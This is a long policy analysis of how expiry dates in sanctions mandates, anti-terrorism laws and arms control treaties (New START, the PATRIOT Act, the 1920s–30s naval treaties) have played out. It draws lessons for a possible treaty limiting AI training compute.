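A year later, neither side had changed its position. In March 2026 the Council voted by eleven to two to hold a debate on Iran, over Russian and Chinese objections that it no longer had any business discussing the matter. On 17 September 2026 the United States asked the Council to extend the restored panel's mandate, which was due to expire nine days later. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*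 (2026) quotes the British ambassador as saying in response that the sanctions "remain fully in force".

The result is not quite a vacuum, because the United States, Britain and France consider the sanctions binding, while Russia and China consider them non-existent. A bank or shipping company in a third country cannot satisfy both sides. Drafters who give a rule an end date usually expect at least to know when it has ended, but here the two sides disagree even about that, because one of them considers the fallback invalid.

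### Why a lapsed system is hard to restart

Opponents of end dates add that a few months without a rule can do lasting harm. Once the legal basis for monitoring lapses, inspectors take other jobs, databases go out of date, and officials who used to answer questions every week lose the habit. A later agreement can restore the legal basis in a day, but rebuilding the staff and working relationships takes longer.

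The Iran panel is the clearest case of a body that was re-established but never staffed. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that snapback revived the panel in September 2025 and the secretary-general proposed members, but the Council never approved them. Diplomats told The National that Russia and China had rejected eight candidates in April 2026. The panel therefore reached the end of its mandate without ever having any experts. The cause was political opposition rather than a shortage of skilled people, so the case supports a slightly different point, that restarting a monitoring body gives its opponents new decisions to block. The MSMT had no such opponents among its members, but its first report still came thirteen months after the North Korea panel ended.

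Lost data may be the most lasting harm from a legal lapse. UN nuclear inspectors have been unable to verify Iran's stock of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. War caused that gap, but a legal lapse that shut inspectors out would create the same problem. When inspectors return, they can measure the material that is there, but for the months they missed they have to rely on records the inspected state kept, which are least reliable if the state had something to hide.

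### Whether a determined party would leave anyway

One objection is that an end date matters little if an unwilling party can withdraw anyway. The United States left the Iran deal years before most of its end dates, and governments have also withdrawn from arms control treaties that had no end date. On this view, parties fail to renew a treaty because their relationship has broken down, and a permanent treaty would have ended just as surely.

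The objection fails for the North Korea panel. Russia had no right to withdraw from the panel or to exempt itself from the panel's investigations. Abolishing a permanent panel would have required nine votes and American consent, and only Russia voted against keeping this one. Russia could end the panel with its veto only because the mandate had to be renewed every year.

Even so, a permanent panel would not have been safe. Russia and China could have refused to approve new experts or used the consensus rule to remove the substance from its reports. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the Iran sanctions committee, unlike its panel, has no fixed term. Yet in September 2026 the committee still had no chair and could not work, because the Council's members had not agreed on who should lead its committees. A party that cannot end an institution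 can often stop it from functioning, although it has to keep obstructing it.

The objection is much stronger for an ordinary treaty with a withdrawal clause. There, the end date matters mainly to a party that is dissatisfied but not determined to leave. Such a government may not want to give notice, explain itself and take the blame for wrecking an agreement. If the agreement is about to expire, the government can raise new conditions, let the talks run out of time and say that both sides failed. If renewal needs everyone's consent, one state out of twenty can also end the limit for all of them, which it usually could not do by withdrawing. An end date would therefore add little risk to a compute treaty between two governments that could each leave on a few months' notice. The risk would be far greater in a treaty that needed the consent of every state with large data centres to continue.

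## The view that end dates mostly lead to routine extensions

National legislatures usually extend laws that are due to expire. In *Do sunset clauses work?*, Blackbourn (2016) found that end dates in British and Australian anti-terrorism laws have "rarely led to the cessation" of the measures. In October 2016 the House of Commons approved an order to continue the Home Secretary's power to impose restrictions on terrorism suspects, which was due to expire that December. It did so without debate, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). On this view, people who hope a deadline will lead to a new bargain and people who fear it will leave a legal vacuum both overestimate its effect, because most legislators would rather extend a law than renegotiate it or let it lapse.

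### What the legal scholars argue, and from what evidence

*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) is the leading defence of temporary law. It combines a history of American practice since colonial times, an analysis of the effort a legislature needs to act, and a case study of the laws Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Gersen argues that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing, but that this difference matters a great deal because acting takes so much effort.

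Gersen would make temporary law the normal response to newly recognised risks, and expects end dates to have two effects. Legislators know little about a new danger when they first respond to it, and an end date gives them a set occasion to use what they have learned since. It also moves part of the decision to a later majority, which may disagree with the one that passed the law. Elbridge Gerry made a related point in the First Congress, when he warned that without an end date the president or a single house could block a law's repeal.

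Gersen does not claim that the second look usually changes much, and some of the history he recounts suggests that it doesn't. Starting in 1976, about half the American states passed laws that ended agencies or regulations unless they survived a periodic review. The reviews took a lot of work, and the laws soon fell out of favor. Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who concluded in 1982 that the reviews had abolished only trivial regulations, which legislatures would probably have repealed anyway.

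Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues against temporary law, mostly from tax and budget evidence. In the early 1990s, fewer than two dozen minor American tax provisions were about to expire, and a decade later more than a hundred had end dates. Budget rules explain much of the growth, because a tax cut that formally ends in a few years looks cheaper than a permanent one, even if Congress intends to renew it. Congress renewed several of the most important cuts at the end of 2010. Kysar adds that each time a provision is about to end, legislators can extract favours from the interest groups that value it, which gives legislators a reason to keep passing renewals.

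Kysar's evidence is hard to apply to security law because a surveillance power has no official cost estimate that an end date can lower. She also recommends a weaker presumption against end dates in emergency or experimental laws.

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that legislators who worry about a broad new security power accept it because it will expire, then fail to narrow it when the date arrives. The clause meant to prevent an overreaction therefore helps make it permanent. She thinks supporters of end dates make wrong assumptions about how the world will have changed by the expiry date and underestimate the president's influence over counterterrorism policy. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, report a similar complaint from Australian critics, who call the end date a "spoonful of sugar"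 that helps bad laws through parliament.

The second half of Berman's argument is easier to check than the first, because anyone can look up what a legislature did when an end date arrived, but not how it would have voted on the original law without one.

### The PATRIOT Act renewals

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks. Two senior legislators from opposite parties, Richard Armey and Patrick Leahy, insisted that 16 of its new powers expire after four years, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The USA PATRIOT Act Sunset Extension Act of 2011* (2011). Two of the 16 remained controversial. Section 206 allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who changes phones. Section 215 let the government obtain a court order for "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation, including business records. In 2004 Congress added the "lone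 wolf" provision, which allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect with no known link to a foreign power or group.

The list below combines the renewals that Liu recorded in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (2021) with a second stopgap extension in early 2006 that the Federalist Society noted.

| Enacted | New end date | Time added | What changed |
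|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | 3 February 2006 | 5 weeks | The date |
| February 2006 | 10 March 2006 | 5 weeks | The date |
| March 2006 | 31 December 2009 for three powers, none for the other 14 | 3 years 10 months | New conditions and audits |
| December 2009 | 28 February 2010 | 2 months | The date |
| February 2010 | 28 February 2011 | 1 year | The date |
| February 2011 | 27 May 2011 | 3 months | The date |
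| May 2011 | 1 June 2015 | 4 years | The date |
| June 2015 | 15 December 2019 | 4 years 6 months | New limits, including an end to bulk collection |

Six of the eight laws changed only the expiry date. Together, those six covered about five and a half of the nearly nine and a half years between the original expiry date and June 2015.

The March 2006 renewal supports both Berman and her opponents. Congress made 14 of the 16 original powers permanent, so for most of them the period before the end date had served as a trial. But a group of senators from both parties had blocked the first version of the renewal in December 2005 over civil liberties, and the two short-term extensions gave them time to win changes. Applicants for a Section 215 order had previously only had to state what the records were for. They now had to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant.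 One of three top FBI officials also had to approve requests for library, medical and certain other sensitive records.

Congress also ordered audits by the Justice Department's inspector general. Some covered national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a court's approval. The auditors found more than 700 cases in which the FBI had improperly obtained telephone records through what it called exigent letters. The deadline for other powers had therefore given Congress a chance to investigate a power that had no expiry date.

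Ahead of the next deadline, in 2009, Leahy negotiated a bill with Republicans, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies that would have extended the three remaining powers with stronger privacy protections. The attorney general endorsed it, but the full Senate did not take it up, and Congress passed short extensions instead. Leahy then asked the attorney general to adopt the protections without legislation, and in December 2010 the attorney general agreed to many of them. The deadline had helped to produce an agreement that would not appear in a count of amended statutes, though without a statute a later attorney general could drop the new practices.

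In May 2011 Congress also extended the lone wolf provision for four more years, two months after a Justice Department official confirmed that the government had never used it.

Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, is more optimistic about end dates. The 2001 law authorising military force against terrorists has no end date, and she argues that adding one would "almost certainly" have produced a narrower version. Congress narrowed the PATRIOT Act at only two of eight renewals, which makes her confidence hard to share, though that may still be better than never having to review the law.

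### Why renewal is the easy vote

Suppose a surveillance power does nothing to prevent attacks, and the chance of an attack next year is 5 per cent with or without it. A senator who votes to let the power lapse runs a 5 per cent risk of being blamed for an attack, while one who votes to renew it runs almost no such risk. Even senators who suspect the power is useless will therefore tend to renew it.

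Warnings before a deadline add to this fear. The Cato Institute's *Manufactured Panic over Patriot Act* quotes an anonymous official who told the *New York Times* that "no one could predict" what a temporary lapse might lead to. It also quotes a *Washington Post* editorial that supported reform but gave priority to avoiding a lapse because the deadline was so close. Officials who want an unchanged extension can therefore benefit from delay, because reform looks more dangerous as the deadline approaches.

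The agencies that use a power also control most of the information about it, so legislators who doubt an agency's briefing have few other sources. FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act* describes a file, released by Senator Jon Kyl before the 2005 deadline, stating that the Justice Department had not met requests for a comprehensive report on the expiring provisions. In February 2011, the heads of the FBI, the National Security Agency and the wider intelligence community personally briefed senators.

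This does not explain why Leahy's bill failed, since the agencies had told senators that its reforms would cause no operational problems. Lack of floor time may explain more, because changing a date does not require the debate that an amendment does. The December 2009 extension was a single section of the annual defence spending law.

### The deadline that did produce reform

The best evidence against the routine-extension view is the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked documents showing that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who called whom and when, but not what they said. The new law ended bulk collection under Section 215 and left the records with the phone companies. The government could then request records connected to a particular person or number.

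Congress had an easier option than reform. A Senate bill would have extended the three powers to 31 July 2015, according to a summary on govinfo, the US government's publications site. Congress did not pass it in time. The powers expired on 1 June, and Congress enacted the reform the next day.

Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* says the end date forced Congress to act, and suggests that without one the phone-records programme might have survived intact. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that reform needed both the end date and Snowden's leaks. The sequence of events favours the second account. Congress had renewed Section 215 seven times without ending bulk collection, and after the leaks two years of public controversy passed without a new statute. Congress passed the reform when a deadline arrived and the public knew about the programme.

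It also helped that President Obama's administration had already narrowed the programme while it waited for Congress to legislate. The White House explained before the deadline that, except in emergencies, analysts now needed a judicial finding before they searched the records, and could follow a chain of calls for two steps instead of three. Reform therefore required less change from the agencies than it would have in 2013. Its supporters were also willing to let the powers lapse, and after 1 June, people who wanted to keep the powers could not treat this as a bluff.

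Congress has since missed other deadlines. It let Section 215 lapse in March 2020. In 2026 it extended Section 702 by 13 days and then by 45, as Fox News' *FISA showdown* reported, before that power also lapsed. Legislatures often extend expiring laws routinely, but only when a majority still prefers the old terms to a lapse.

### Whether treaties get the same easy renewals

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, an article that models how Congress renews expiring laws, argues that renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the fallback, the permanent policy that applies if the temporary one expires, rather than on the temporary policy itself. Few legislators wanted the fallback for Section 215, an older law that covered the records of only four kinds of business, such as vehicle rental firms and storage facilities. Under most treaties the fallback is no limit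 at all, and every party whose consent is required has the same role as those key legislators.

That requirement makes a long run of renewals less reassuring than it looks. Suppose two governments are each independently 95 per cent likely to accept any given renewal. Their treaty then has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving five renewals. An assembly of a hundred members who were each 95 per cent likely to vote yes would almost always reach a majority. A single veto ended the UN panel on North Korea after fourteen years of renewals, and the panel would have survived under majority rule.

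Congress also needs more than a bare majority to renew a law, since both houses must agree and the president can veto the bill. But American politicians all answer to the same public if the law lapses. A foreign government that refuses to renew a treaty may gain from the lapse, and its own public may approve.

A compute threshold also differs from most of the laws in this literature because it limits private conduct, whereas they give the government powers. Agencies that hold a surveillance power argue for its renewal. When a limit on private conduct is about to end, the people with the most detailed knowledge are often those it restricts, and many of them will want it gone. Gersen mentions the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons, which Congress passed for ten years and let lapse in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. One case proves little, but it is a reason for caution about using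 the PATRIOT Act to predict what would happen to a compute limit.

The routine-extension view fits best where a treaty lets a majority renew the figure in its annex. The danger there is that the parties keep renewing a threshold that no longer works. Congress extended the PATRIOT Act's three remaining temporary powers without changes from the end of 2009 to June 2015. If training needs halved every year, a compute threshold left unchanged for that long would miss the systems it was meant to catch, because they could be trained with about a fortieth of the permitted computation.

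## New START: an end date that brought no successor

The United States and Russia extended New START once, in February 2021, two days before it would have ended, and changed only its end date. Russia later offered to keep the limits for another year, but the United States had not formally replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the two countries had no successor ready.

### What the treaty allowed

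Article XIV of New START, formally the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, set a term of ten years from February 2011. The treaty would end sooner if the two governments replaced it with another agreement on the same kinds of weapons, just as New START had ended the 2002 Moscow Treaty early. If either government raised the question of an extension, both had to consider it, and they could extend the treaty "for a period of no more than five years".

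The article does not contain the word "once", so it is a little unclear whether the two governments could have split the five years into several shorter extensions. Both sides described it as a single extension. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, called it "one-time" in a Geneva speech that his delegation circulated as a *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, and the Russian state agency TASS uses similar words. The question no longer mattered by 2026 because the 2021 extension had used all five years. Any further binding extension would have required both countries to ratify an amendment, which in the United States takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

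Article II gave each country three limits: 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that the third limit kept either side from holding a large stock of empty launchers that it could fill quickly. Warheads in storage did not count, so a country could put one warhead on a missile built for three, store the other two, and count only one. Each warhead on a missile counted separately, but a heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry.

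### The extension of 2021

President Obama's administration briefly considered an extension in 2016 but did not raise it with Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). President Trump's first administration did little about an extension for three years. In 2020 its officials met the Russians several times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). The U.S. officials asked for limits on Russia's tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and which New START did not cover, and they invited China, which declined. Late that year Trump offered a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, but Russia refused.

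Two weeks after taking office, President Biden agreed with President Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years. Relations were already poor. The Moscow Times (2021) reported that the United States was also demanding that Russia free the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and was investigating Russian election meddling and a large cyberattack.

So the first deadline led to a routine extension. Trump had tried to use the deadline to win new terms, but Russia may have seen little point in making concessions for a short extension when the next president might grant a long one without them.

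The extra time did lead to talks. In 2021 the two governments opened a Strategic Stability Dialogue to prepare for future arms control. The United States wanted an agreement on all Russian nuclear weapons, and Russia also wanted to discuss missile defence, outer space and non-nuclear weapons. The two sides met three times, according to Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Washington broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when the treaty still had four years to run.

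### What Russia had already stopped

Most of the treaty's verification ended well before the treaty expired. Both governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus. The joint commission last met in October 2021, and in August 2022 Russia stopped cooperating with inspections in protest at American support for Ukraine, The Independent reported. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation. He wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and he wanted future talks to include France and Britain.

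New START let a government withdraw, but Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators, said it did not let Putin suspend Russia's participation. The American government said the suspension was legally invalid and Russia was still bound by the treaty. It then withheld its own data and notifications as countermeasures. The dates below come mainly from the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025).

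| What the treaty provided | When it stopped |
|---|---|
| Inspections | March 2020; Russia barred their return in August 2022 |
| Meetings of the joint commission | After October 2021 |
| Russian data and notifications | 28 February 2023 |
| American data updates | March 2023 |
| American notifications | June 2023 |
| Legal limits on deployed weapons | 5 February 2026 |
| Legal ban on interfering with the other side's monitoring satellites | 5 February 2026 |

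The last row deserves more attention than it has had. After 2023, each side could check the limits only with satellites and other national intelligence, and New START's ban on jamming these ended when the treaty expired in February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026) mentions the loss of this ban among the concerns that American experts raised before the expiry.

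The expiry also ended reporting duties within the American government. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the executive branch to report each year on how the treaty was working, certify that American satellites could monitor Russian compliance, and warn of any sign that Russia planned to exceed the limits. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* points out that these requirements lasted only as long as the treaty. Congress could restore them by statute, without Russia's agreement. But nobody arranged in 2010 for them to outlast the treaty, so American legislators lost information about Russian forces just as the legal limits on those forces ended.

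The expiry's effect on the limits depends on whether one accepts the Russian or the American legal view. Russia said in 2023 that it had suspended the treaty but would stay within its numerical limits, so in its view it moved from one voluntary promise to another in February 2026. In the American view, the expiry ended a legal obligation on both countries. The United States had never claimed to be free of the limits before then, so the expiry arguably gave it more new freedom than it gave Russia.

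### How many warheads Russia had in 2024

The State Department could not determine that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads throughout 2024. It had high confidence that Russia had carried out no large-scale activity above the treaty's limits, but it said Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small ..." for part of it. The department called this a serious compliance concern, though it did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

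Inspections would have reduced this kind of doubt. During inspections, the host declared how many warheads each missile at a base carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year. The department conceded that inspections and data would still have left some uncertainty about the exact number. Russia repeated in December 2024 that it intended to keep to the limits but would not discuss American concerns. Its Foreign Ministry had said earlier that its rearmament fitted within the limits, according to an article that Stanford's arms control centre, CISAC, reproduces in *Conversation on high ceilings*.

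Gottemoeller (2026), in *Hearing before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, testified that New START had kept Russia to its limits despite the suspension, and that American satellites and other national means had confirmed this. Her statement goes further than the State Department's finding, but the two are consistent if she meant that Russia stayed at roughly 1,550. A small excess probably mattered little militarily but did more harm politically, because a government that cannot certify the other side's compliance has a hard time arguing for another year of restraint.

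### An offer without a formal reply

On 22 September 2025 Putin proposed that both countries keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty ended. The proposal did not include verification, and it required the United States to avoid steps that would upset the balance of deterrence. Russia might have applied this vague condition to new American missile defences.

The Congressional Research Service noted that a non-binding commitment might not need Senate approval, so Trump could perhaps have accepted the proposal with a public statement. He told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me". In January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires." *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reported that the Russian Foreign Ministry confirmed on 4 February, the day before the expiry, that it had received no formal response. On 5 February Trump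 wrote that the United States should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one.

DiNanno set out the American case in Geneva on 6 February. The limits dated from 2010, when China had a small arsenal, and he expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. He said the treaty covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons, but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile and none of China's. Russia had also tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo that the treaty did not limit, and he put its tactical weapons "in the thousands". *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*, an article on the Russian military site Topwar, relays an annual survey by American researchers that gives the American intelligence estimate as between 1,000 and 2,000.

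Russia's record made it easier to argue against an extension. Mast (2026), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio that Russia had repeatedly violated the treaty while it constrained the United States. Two of the three former officials who testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 3 February opposed an extension, according to Defense Daily's *One-Year New START Extension May Not Be In The Cards*. The Lokmat Times reported that one of them, Admiral Charles Richard, a former commander of American nuclear forces, said he would not recommend another year unless inspections and data exchanges resumed.

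The third witness, Gottemoeller, accepted that the United States had to prepare for a larger Chinese arsenal, but thought another year under the limits would give it time to do so without also facing a Russian build-up. A congressional commission on which she served had found in 2023 that Russia's active warhead and missile production lines would let it expand its forces if it discarded the limits. She also said New START's omissions did not justify abandoning it, since the United States had always meant to address tactical weapons in the next negotiation.

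The Arms Control Association made a similar case. Its *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) described Putin's offer as a way to create time for negotiating a new framework. Its director, Kimball, criticised the administration in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026) for giving up limits on Russia because it wanted to do something about China. The association doubted that a better treaty was coming. *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that Trump had talked about such negotiations since 2019 without advancing a coherent plan.

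Part of this disagreement is about how long it takes to add warheads. Gottemoeller's opponents said the process might take several years, and that each year under the limits therefore delayed the American response to China. She replied that a year of limits would not stop the planning. That seems right, but the limits seem more likely to delay physical work, such as reopening submarine launch tubes that the navy had converted to comply with the treaty.

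Some opponents also worried that one extension would "create a political dynamic in which recurring renewals become expected". They agreed with the view that extensions become routine, and opposed the first one for that reason. Gottemoeller's argument is open to this objection, because in February 2027, after a one-year extension, China would still be building and Russia could still add warheads quickly, so the same reasons for an extension would apply.

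### Forces since the expiry

On the day the treaty ended, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian representatives in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the limits informally for six months while they resumed arms control negotiations, but that neither president had agreed to it. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussions, but American officials did not. Two days later, the podcast hosts Lewis and Stein (2026) described a reported "handshake deal" in *(Just Like) New START is Over*. The evidence that the two sides discussed an understanding is stronger than the evidence that they reached one.

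Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He thought the United States was in no hurry to exceed them. DiNanno had declined to make a similar commitment and said that the president could order the use of weapons then in reserve.

Both countries could add a great many warheads without building new missiles. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates of what each could add:

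| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 warheads | About 400 warheads |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 warheads | 200 to 300 warheads |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons | Hundreds of weapons |

The bombers would be quickest, because crews could load weapons stored at their bases within days or weeks. Submarines would take many months, since each has to return to port. Refilling 50 empty American missile silos would probably take several years. A full build-up on both sides is unlikely, but it could nearly double the two deployed arsenals.

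In July 2025, while the treaty was still in force, Congress provided $62 million to reopen converted launch tubes on submarines, for work after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty's end. This preparation broke no rule, but critics of end dates predict such behaviour. Preparation alone could not raise the number of deployed warheads, and the work faced considerable opposition inside the government.

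Public evidence about what either side has deployed since February 2026 is thin. The survey relayed by Topwar estimates that Russia had about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in March 2026: 892 on land-based missiles, 704 on submarine missiles and 200 at bomber bases. This total is about 250 above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but it does not show that Russia added warheads after the treaty ended, because the survey counts the weapons at bomber bases, whereas the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Missile warheads alone total 1,596, but an outside estimate is too rough to establish an excess of 46, and the treaty did not count missiles that had been removed from submarines for long repairs. The survey also describes Russia's forces only a month after the expiry, which is too early to show much of a response.

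There is even less evidence about the American side. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian military analyst, said later in 2026 that the United States would probably expand its arsenal but had not yet decided to, according to *Напоминание триады* on the Russian news site NSN. This is only one analyst's opinion. Both countries may still be observing the limits, but without inspections or data exchanges, outsiders cannot confirm it and neither government can be sure about the other.

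### From Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen

The administration called for multilateral talks with Russia and China as soon as the treaty ended. On 6 February, China's disarmament ambassador said that China would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations "at this stage", though he urged Washington to accept Russia's offer on the old limits. By 5 August, six months after the treaty ended, the United States and Russia had no dialogue, according to a source in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How America's 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

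Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the United States for the lapse, arguing in Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) that Washington wanted to be free to use its reserve warheads. Sputnik is state media, and Gatilov had an obvious interest in this account. He also left out his own government's suspension of the treaty. Still, DiNanno had listed the same freedom among the United States' gains.

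The first top-level result came on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. They set no timetable, and their joint statement did not mention treaty negotiations. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In Reuters' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, Trump called a mutual limit "a very hard thing for me as a president to do" but said he would keep bringing it up.

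The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis for expecting negotiations soon, let alone for discussing their format. He also wanted any agreement to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies, according to RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement before the meeting did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. But the December issue of Arms Control Today still reported no steps toward limits.

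The two countries still carry out several Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, and they have an agreement to notify each other before certain missile launches. These measures did not depend on New START, so they survived the treaty's expiry. The same article suggests that the three powers could voluntarily adopt New START's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which China is unlikely to reach even if it fills all its launchers. That would make the limit easier for China to accept, but the limit would do little about the Chinese build-up that worries Washington.

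### Whether another clause would have saved it

The approaching deadlines prompted offers. Trump proposed a conditional extension a few months before the first, and Putin made his proposal a few months before the second. Biden's administration had acted earlier, saying in June 2023 that it was ready to discuss, without conditions, a framework to follow New START (Madhani, 2023, *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty*). None of these offers led to negotiations on a successor. Russia wanted overall relations to improve first, and two days before the treaty expired Ryabkov was still asking for "far-reaching shifts" in American policy.

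The lapse may have helped produce the promise made at Shenzhen, as supporters of end dates might argue, but Trump had been talking about negotiations with Russia and China since 2019, when the treaty was in force. The promise also came nine months after the limits ended, and it is much weaker than what the two countries gave up.

The end date was also poorly suited to the agreement Washington wanted, because that agreement needed China's consent. China was not bound by the American and Russian limits and would have liked them to continue. But it evidently preferred a lapse to limits on its own growing arsenal, so the deadline gave it little reason to agree. A compute treaty could have the same problem if its two original members let it expire to bring in a third country whose developers were catching up.

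The cap on extensions mattered less in 2026 than it might have. DiNanno said that the treaty could not legally be extended, and that extending it would have been a mistake even if it could. Putin's informal offer had also given Washington a way around the cap. But the cap would have mattered a good deal to a president who wanted to continue the treaty. It would have prevented him from renewing the whole treaty with Putin, including the legal duty to allow inspections, as Biden did in 2021. The most he could have obtained without the Senate was a political promise about the numerical limits.

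A clause allowing only short extensions might have done worse. If the two governments had renewed one year at a time from 2021, they would have had to renew in February 2022, just before the invasion of Ukraine, and again on 5 February 2023, 16 days before Putin announced the suspension. Russia chose to keep the limits even after the suspension, so it might have agreed to renew. But each renewal would have given both governments a chance to demand something in return, at the worst point in their relations for decades. The five-year extension avoided that, and the limits lasted until 2026.

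Tacit renewal is the alternative most likely to have changed the result. For more than four months the United States did not formally answer Putin's offer, and that inaction let the treaty expire when it would have continued under tacit renewal. In his January remark, Trump sounded content to accept whatever happened by default, but he might have withdrawn from the treaty if that had been necessary to end it. His first administration had withdrawn from two other arms control treaties, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty on observation flights, and DiNanno cited Russian violations as the reason for both.

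A treaty of unlimited duration would have faced the same risk, since the United States could have left on three months' notice. It would have had to give reasons, but could have cited China's build-up and Russia's suspension. Either clause would have made the administration openly choose to end the limits and take the blame. That might have been enough to keep an indifferent government in the treaty, though probably not one as convinced as DiNanno that the limits harmed the United States.

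## What happened when earlier arms control agreements reached their end dates

Whenever a limit on warships or long-range nuclear arms has run to its end date, no successor has been in force the next day. This happened most recently with New START. Earlier gaps lasted seven months after the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, fourteen months after START I, and more than seventeen years after the first American-Soviet limit on missiles. The longest gap did less damage than one might expect, because for its first nine years both sides kept roughly to limits that did not legally bind them.

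The table counts each gap from the end date to the day the next binding limit on the same kind of weapon took effect.

| Agreement | End date | Written fallback | Successor in force | Gap | Conduct in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 31 December 1936, after Japan's notice | Continues unless a party gives two years' notice | 29 July 1937, without Japan or Italy | 7 months | Britain started two battleships at once, within the successor's limits |
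| London Naval Treaty (1930) | 31 December 1936 | None for most ship limits; submarine rules permanent | 29 July 1937, without Japan or Italy | 7 months | As above |
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972) | 3 October 1977 | None | 5 December 1994 (START I) | 17 years 2 months | Informal restraint until 1986 |
| START I (1991) | 5 December 2009 | None, but the parties could agree to five more years | 5 February 2011 (New START) | 14 months | Political promise, no inspections |
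| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | None; decision due 25 years after 5 March 1970 | A conference chooses the length of the extension | Not needed | None | Not applicable |

### Japan's notice

The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could each keep. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Under Article XXIII (reproduced by San Diego State University), the treaty ran until 31 December 1936 and would then continue until two years after any party gave notice, when it would end for all five. This was close to tacit renewal, the kind of clause that might have kept New START in force after February 2026.

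Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for giving notice if the treaty was to end on schedule. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the naval ratio and could not accept letting the treaty continue. He added that Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed. Japan seems to have been reluctant to take the blame alone, but it still chose to leave.

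The American secretary of state, Hull (1934), answered in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* that the limits would remain in force for two more years, which left time to negotiate. The Washington treaty also required a conference within a year of any notice of termination. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, required a conference in 1935 to draft its replacement, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. That conference opened in London on 9 December 1935. Japan demanded equal tonnage, the United States and Britain refused, and Japan walked out.

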